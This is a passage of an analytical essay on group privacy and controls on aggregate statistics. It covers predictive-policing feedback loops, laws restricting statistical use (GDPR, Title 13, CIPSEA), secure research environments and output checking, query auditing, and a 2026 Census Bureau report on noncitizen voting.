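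Ensign (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that this kind of loop arises in a mathematical model of policing. In the model, crimes that residents report weaken the loop but don't remove it. In the example, if residents also reported 55 offences a month in North and 50 in South, the split would settle at about 55 shifts to 45, much closer to the 52 to 48 that would match the real crime rates. Ensign also showed that police can stop the loop by adjusting the data they feed into the software. Here, they could divide the offences found in each district by the number of shifts there, which gives the correct ratio of 1.1 to 1.

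Evidence from real police forces is thinner than the theory might suggest. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites research by Kristian Lum and William Isaac as showing that PredPol, a widely used forecasting program, sends police back to mostly Black neighbourhoods, but their 2016 study was a simulation. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug records from Oakland, whose police did not use the program, and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested similar levels of drug use. The company says PredPol does not forecast drug crime.

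In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler published results from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Patrols followed forecasts from PredPol, a company Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded, on some days and maps drawn by human analysts on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Because the trial compared two ways of choosing hotspots, it could not show whether both sent too many police to the same neighbourhoods. In an earlier trial, an overlapping team attributed a 7.4% fall in crime to the forecasts, a benefit that residents of the patrolled areas would share.

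In 2021, the news site The Markup analysed millions of PredPol forecasts and found that they more often targeted neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. However, in the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the targeted areas were about the same on days with and without a forecast. This is evidence against a strong short-term feedback loop through arrests, but it provides little evidence about the effects of years of extra patrols. The risk of such a loop is probably greatest for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, and smaller for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report.

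### Group privacy

Group privacy is a group's interest in limiting what others can learn about it and do to it as a group, even when nobody can identify a member. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who helped develop the idea, compared most people to sardines, because the fisherman wants the shoal rather than any particular fish.

Anonymity doesn't protect a group from harm that doesn't depend on knowing who its members are. In 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' combined exercise routes, without names. In remote parts of Afghanistan and Syria, the bright lines mostly showed where soldiers jogged around military bases. The map could endanger everyone on a base, including people who had never used the app.

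Consent does not prevent these harms because one person's refusal barely changes the total. If one of 40 Japanese Americans on a block had refused to answer the census, the map would have shown 39, and the Army would still have removed all 40. People can also be harmed by uses of their data that they did not agree to. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research, then learned that researchers had also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. Arizona State University settled with 41 of them for $700,000 in 2010, but the findings concerned the whole tribe.

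A right to group privacy would be hard to exercise. The Havasupai have a tribal council that can speak for them, but residents of North district have no such body, and self-employed tenants under 35 may not know that a bank treats them as a group. Anthropic avoids this difficulty in its rules for conversation summaries by not counting population-level inference as a privacy harm.

Stronger privacy technology doesn't solve the problem either. Apple has used a differential privacy method to check for bias in its digital identity cards. The method analyses data on each person's phone instead of a central server and adds noise. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Apple helped to found, held two expert meetings about it. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* reports that the experts did not think the method was enough, on its own, to deal with the harms of collecting demographic data. *How to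 Analyze Data while Preserving User Privacy*, also from Partnership on AI, considers risks to communities as well as individuals. It says some risks remain, such as assigning people to the wrong social category and using their data in ways they did not expect.

These are expert opinions, not experimental results, but they are consistent with the guarantee of differential privacy, which does not cover what a community's records reveal when combined.

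### What withholding group figures would hide

A government could stop collecting the figures. After the Second World War, the Netherlands removed religion from its census and population register, and a 1978 French law sharply restricted computer records of people's racial origins and religious opinions. Seltzer and Anderson consider this the ultimate safeguard, but note that nobody can be sure which categories of people a future government will target, since past victims have included city dwellers and people with advanced education. They also note that missing figures hide discrimination and need. In the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable groups have been among the strongest supporters of detailed statistics, because programmes to redress past discrimination depend on them.

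Kenneth Prewitt, who apologised for the 1942 tables as the Census Bureau's director, has pointed out that the government routinely uses census data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Partnership on AI's experts also wanted companies to carefully collect key demographic data to find harms to groups. Researchers needed results for Black patients as a group to find that the kidney equations misjudged them. In the policing example, an auditor who had the number of shifts and recorded offences in each district could quickly expose the loop. Without the shift figures, the auditor would see only that North had a lot of crime.

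An aggregate-only restriction allows all of these checks, but it would also let an official planning a raid see the same table that a civil rights lawyer sees. Withholding the table from both could protect the official later, since prosecutors have used population statistics as evidence of human rights abuses.

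## Rules on how aggregates may be used

A rule on use limits who may request a figure and what they may do with it, so it can treat an official planning a raid differently from a civil rights lawyer who wants the same table. An aggregate-only restriction contains no such limit, but laws on official statistics have long combined limits on output with limits on use.

### The legal meaning of "statistical"

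The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relaxes some duties for organisations that process personal data for statistical purposes. Its *Recital 162*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, explains the term and sets two conditions. The result must be aggregate data, and nobody may use the result or the underlying data "in support of measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person".

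The first condition is an aggregate-only restriction. The second covers uses of aggregates that this restriction still allows, such as a loan officer refusing an applicant because of her district's default rate.

However, the recital would probably not stop the officer. Courts use it to interpret the GDPR, but it creates no duties of its own, and a bank that keeps loan records for lending does not need to claim a statistical purpose.

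The UK's Data Protection Act 2018, as passed, made a similar condition legally binding but worded it more narrowly. According to guidance from the UK Statistics Authority (UKSA), an organisation loses the special treatment if it processes data to make decisions about "a particular data subject", unless the purpose includes approved medical research. A data subject is someone whose data the organisation is processing. A first-time applicant has no record in the bank's loan data, so a decision about her would probably fall outside that wording.

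Two American laws also restrict both how data may be used and what may be disclosed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13* quotes the law on census data, which bars officials from using the information for anything except the statistical purposes for which people supplied it. A separate clause bars publications that identify a person or business. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) applies to any federal agency that collects data for statistical purposes under a promise of confidentiality. Counsel Stack's *Confidential information protection* gives the act's stated aims, which are to prevent unauthorised disclosure in identifiable form and any non-statistical use.

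CIPSEA's use rule is narrower than the EU's. The U.S. Code (2018) defines a non-statistical purpose as a use of data "in identifiable form" that affects a particular respondent's rights or benefits, for example in law enforcement. The rule therefore does not cover a lender who counts a published default rate against an applicant, because the rate is not identifiable data.

CustomsMobile's *Wrongful disclosure of information* gives the maximum penalty under Title 13 as five years in prison and a $5,000 fine, though general federal sentencing law allows fines of up to $250,000 for most felonies. CustomsMobile also reproduces the CIPSEA clause, which sets a maximum of five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both. Both clauses punish disclosure, and neither mentions an official who misuses the data inside the agency without passing it on, so the use rule has weaker backing than the output rule.

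These duties fall on people and institutions. Staff swear an oath, and a clause published on GovInfo lets agencies appoint outside agents only for statistical work and under the same limits. A language model can't swear an oath or be imprisoned, so the person who runs it is responsible for what happens to its output. Medicare's rule on individual circumstances and the SCHUFA judgment also impose duties on organisations, whatever their software produces.

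### Sending the code to the data

A rule on how data may be used is hard to enforce if nobody can see what users are doing. Many holders of sensitive data therefore let researchers work only inside a secure environment, and the holders check everything that leaves it.

OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford and its partners built in 2020 to study COVID-19, is a strict example. It runs inside the data centres of the companies that store most English family doctors' records and covers about 58 million people. A researcher writes a program on an ordinary computer and tests it on made-up records. OpenSAFELY then runs the program on the real records and publishes a log of the code. The researcher never browses a patient's file, and two trained checkers review the results before release. Usually, counts of seven or fewer are hidden and the others are rounded to the nearest five.

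This still allows useful research. In its first large study, the team analysed the records of 17 million adults, 10,926 of whom had died of COVID-19, and measured how the risk of dying from it varied with age, ethnicity and existing illness.

To use a system like this, the bank's loan officer would first have to describe a research project and have it approved. Then he would have to publish code that narrowed the borrowers down to self-employed tenants aged 25 to 34 in one district, and wait for two people to review the answer. With 40 applications to process that day, he would give up. A chatbot that answers in seconds removes this delay, which is part of the protection.

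### Five questions about access

Secure environments often organise their controls under the "Five Safes", a framework that Felix Ritchie and colleagues developed at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s.

| Part | Question | Does an aggregate-only restriction address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | No |
| Safe people | Will the users follow the rules? | No |
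| Safe settings | Does the system prevent unauthorised access? | Only if users can't reach the data any other way |
| Safe data | How much could the data reveal about a person? | No |
| Safe outputs | Could the results expose anyone? | Partly, since exact totals can reveal records |

The Five Safes framework lists questions but sets no standard for the answers. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and David Watts criticised it in 2020 for giving organisations no reason to prefer strong technical measures, and for treating the risk of disclosure as fixed when it can grow over time. The criticism is fair, since an agency could declare a project "safe" because a minister wanted it. But organisations that use the framework at least have to ask what the data is for.

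### What output checkers look for

European guidelines from 2010 give checkers rules of thumb. Each cell in a table should cover at least ten people or businesses. No cell should contain more than 90% of its row or column, because a reader could then guess almost every member's answer. The largest business should not account for more than half of a total. A statistical model should have at least ten more observations than estimated weights. Checkers also look for earlier tables that someone could subtract from the new one. This check is harder because it depends on everything already released.

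The figures that the loan officer used to judge his applicant would pass the numerical rules. Her group had 42 borrowers, 13 in default and 29 not, so both cells exceed ten and neither contains more than 90% of the group. The checkers protect those 42 borrowers, but only the question about safe projects protects the applicant.

Secure environments rarely publish how often their checkers miss a risky table. If two checkers each missed 5% of risky tables and their mistakes were unrelated, one in 400 would get through. The real rate could be much higher, because two people with the same training are likely to overlook the same things.

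Software can do the routine checks. A British project called SACRO built tools that apply rules like these while a researcher is making a table, then send a report to a human checker. The checker can accept an exception, such as a small cell that reveals nothing sensitive.

AI agents fit this arrangement better as analysts than as checkers. The system that Boyle and colleagues tested in English general practices already works in a similar way, although an output checker would block the lists of patients it produces. The language model that Annamalai and colleagues tested as a checker on their copy of Clio flagged none of the leaks they had collected.

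Agents could also overwhelm the human checkers. If an agent produced 500 tables a day and a checker needed ten minutes for each, one day's output would take 83 hours of work to review, or 167 if two people had to check every table. An operator would have to limit the number of tables or accept less careful checks.

### When a refusal gives away the answer

An operator might hope to replace the checkers with software that refuses any question whose answer would expose someone. This is called query auditing, and it can fail because the refusal itself carries information. Suppose the bank's tool reports the largest debt in any group:

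1. The officer asks for the largest debt among Ana, Ben and Carla, and gets €90,000.
2. The officer asks for the largest debt among Ana and Ben, and the tool refuses.
3. The officer concludes that Carla owes €90,000.

If Ana or Ben had owed €90,000, the second answer would have been safe, because it would not have shown what Carla owed. The tool refused because the true answer was lower, which meant the €90,000 debt had to be Carla's. An officer who knows how the tool works can infer this from the refusal. The same inference works with 499 borrowers in place of Ana and Ben, so a minimum group size doesn't prevent it.

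In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. The tool must decide whether to refuse a new question using only that question and past questions and answers, not the true answer to the new question. In the example, the second answer could expose Carla for some possible set of debts, so the tool would refuse to give it regardless of what Ana and Ben really owed. The officer could have predicted this refusal and therefore learns nothing from it. The drawback is that the tool also refuses when Ana owes €90,000, even though the answer would then be harmless.

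If the amounts being totaled, such as incomes, could be anything, the tool can use algebra to check whether any combination of the questions isolates one person. This check would catch the officer who combined three totals from districts A and B to find one borrower's income. Yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone has defaulted, are much harder to check. In 2000, Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that determining whether a set of exact counts reveals someone's answer is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set of questions.

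An auditor also can't see what the officer already knows or has heard from colleagues. A privacy budget with added noise handles both problems better, as long as everyone draws on the same budget. A refusal because the budget has run out doesn't depend on the data, so it reveals nothing about them.

### The Census Bureau's report on noncitizen voters

Controls on use depend on the institution that runs them, and the US Census Bureau has recently come under political pressure. On 18 August 2026 it published *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis*. The seven-page report has no named author and alleges that more than 24,000 noncitizens voted in the 2020 presidential election.

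According to the report, the team matched a commercial list of voters with federal records on immigration, visas, passports and Social Security. The team counted a voter as a noncitizen if a federal source listed the person as one and no record indicated citizenship by election day. It classed more than 128 million voter records as belonging to citizens and had over 32 million left to analyse. The report cites a provision on crime statistics dating back to 1902 as its legal authority. It also says the team saw no names, because the Bureau's matching system replaces them with anonymous codes.

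The report applies the usual output controls. It rounds the counts, replaces the figure for Wyoming with a label because it is below 15, and carries an approval number from the Bureau's disclosure review. Readers can still tell that Wyoming had at least one alleged case, since the Bureau uses that label only for counts of 1 to 14. An aggregate-only restriction would have allowed the whole document.

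The critics object to how the Bureau used the data. The American Statistical Association (2026) said the work was contrary to the Bureau's mission and the law, quoted the Title 13 ban on non-statistical use, and asked the Bureau to renounce the report. Oversight Democrats (2026), from a House of Representatives committee, argued that the 1902 provision lets the Bureau collect crime figures during the decennial census but not merge government and commercial records to draw its own conclusions. They demanded that the Bureau withdraw the report.

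NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting on noncitizen* (2026) reports that the Bureau had bought the voter file to improve its surveys and census operations. The head of the company that sold it told NPR that the 2024 contract documents did not mention a search for noncitizen voters. An unnamed Bureau employee said that career staff had not done the analysis and that the team included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Donald Trump's first administration. The Bureau, the institute and the White House did not respond to NPR's requests for comment.

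The count may also be badly wrong. Richer (2026), in *The Census Bureau’s Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, stresses that the report gives no error rates, although the alleged noncitizens make up only 0.019% of the records examined. If the matching wrongly tied one in 5,000 citizens to a noncitizen's file, that alone would produce about 25,600 cases. The voter file contained no Social Security numbers, which makes such mistakes more likely. Richer oversaw the response when a private firm did a similar exercise in Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2021. The firm flagged 34,278 registration records, and the county agreed with 37 of those flags.

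Trump said the report proved that more than 24,000 noncitizens had voted illegally, and the White House account posted that he had won the election. Even if every case were real, there would be too few to change the result. Joe Biden won Arizona by 10,457 votes, and the report alleges 1,100 noncitizen voters there.

It is less clear than the critics suggest that the Bureau broke the law. Publishing a count for each state doesn't by itself affect any identifiable voter's rights, so the report may not meet CIPSEA's definition of a non-statistical use. Title 13 has a broader rule on use, but much of the data came from a company and from other agencies, and lawyers could dispute how much of it the rule covers. The critics have a stronger case when they object to the purpose of the work. O'Hara, who used to run the Bureau's centre for research on highly sensitive records, objects in *Dissecting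 the "Beginning Analysis" of Noncitizen Voting* that analysts apparently gained access to such records for work that did not benefit the Bureau.

### From a count back to names

The Bureau's software had to classify individual voters to produce the total of 24,000. The report publishes only that total, but the classifications could become a list of suspects if someone matched the codes to names again.

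Georgia soon asked for something close to that. Its Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, wrote to the Bureau's acting director to request "all the identifying information" it had used to detect 400 alleged noncitizen voters in the state. The request was reasonable, because his office can't investigate a total, and its own audit in 2024 had found fewer than a dozen noncitizens who had ever voted in Georgia. But if the Bureau agreed, it would be using statistical records to help the state investigate named people. Richer raised the same concern in late August, asking whether the Bureau would refer the records to states or law enforcement.

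The rules against such pressure also became weaker. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* found that the Commerce Department, the Bureau's parent, had removed the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The revision is dated 19 August, the day after the Bureau's report came out. Robert Santos, the Bureau's director under Joe Biden, speculated that the department may have changed the policy to fit what it had just done. The department did not respond to NPR's questions.

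A department can rewrite its own policy in a day, as one did in June when it banned adding noise to statistics. A law is harder to change, but Congress suspended the confidentiality rules for census data in 1942. The safest technical measures are those an institution can't reverse, such as destroying the keys that connect codes to names. But researchers could then no longer add new records about the same people.

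Public logs would have made the August report easier to judge, though they would not have prevented it. Oversight Democrats complain that the report doesn't list all its datasets or define a "high-confidence" match, and the watchdog group CREW had to file a formal request for records about it. If the Bureau had published its code as OpenSAFELY does, outsiders could have checked the matching rules within days.

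The bank could use this idea by sending a copy of every query to an outside auditor, so that a manager who told officers to judge applicants by group default rates could not delete the evidence. The auditor would need the loan decisions as well as the queries, because an officer can note a default rate and use it to refuse someone months later.
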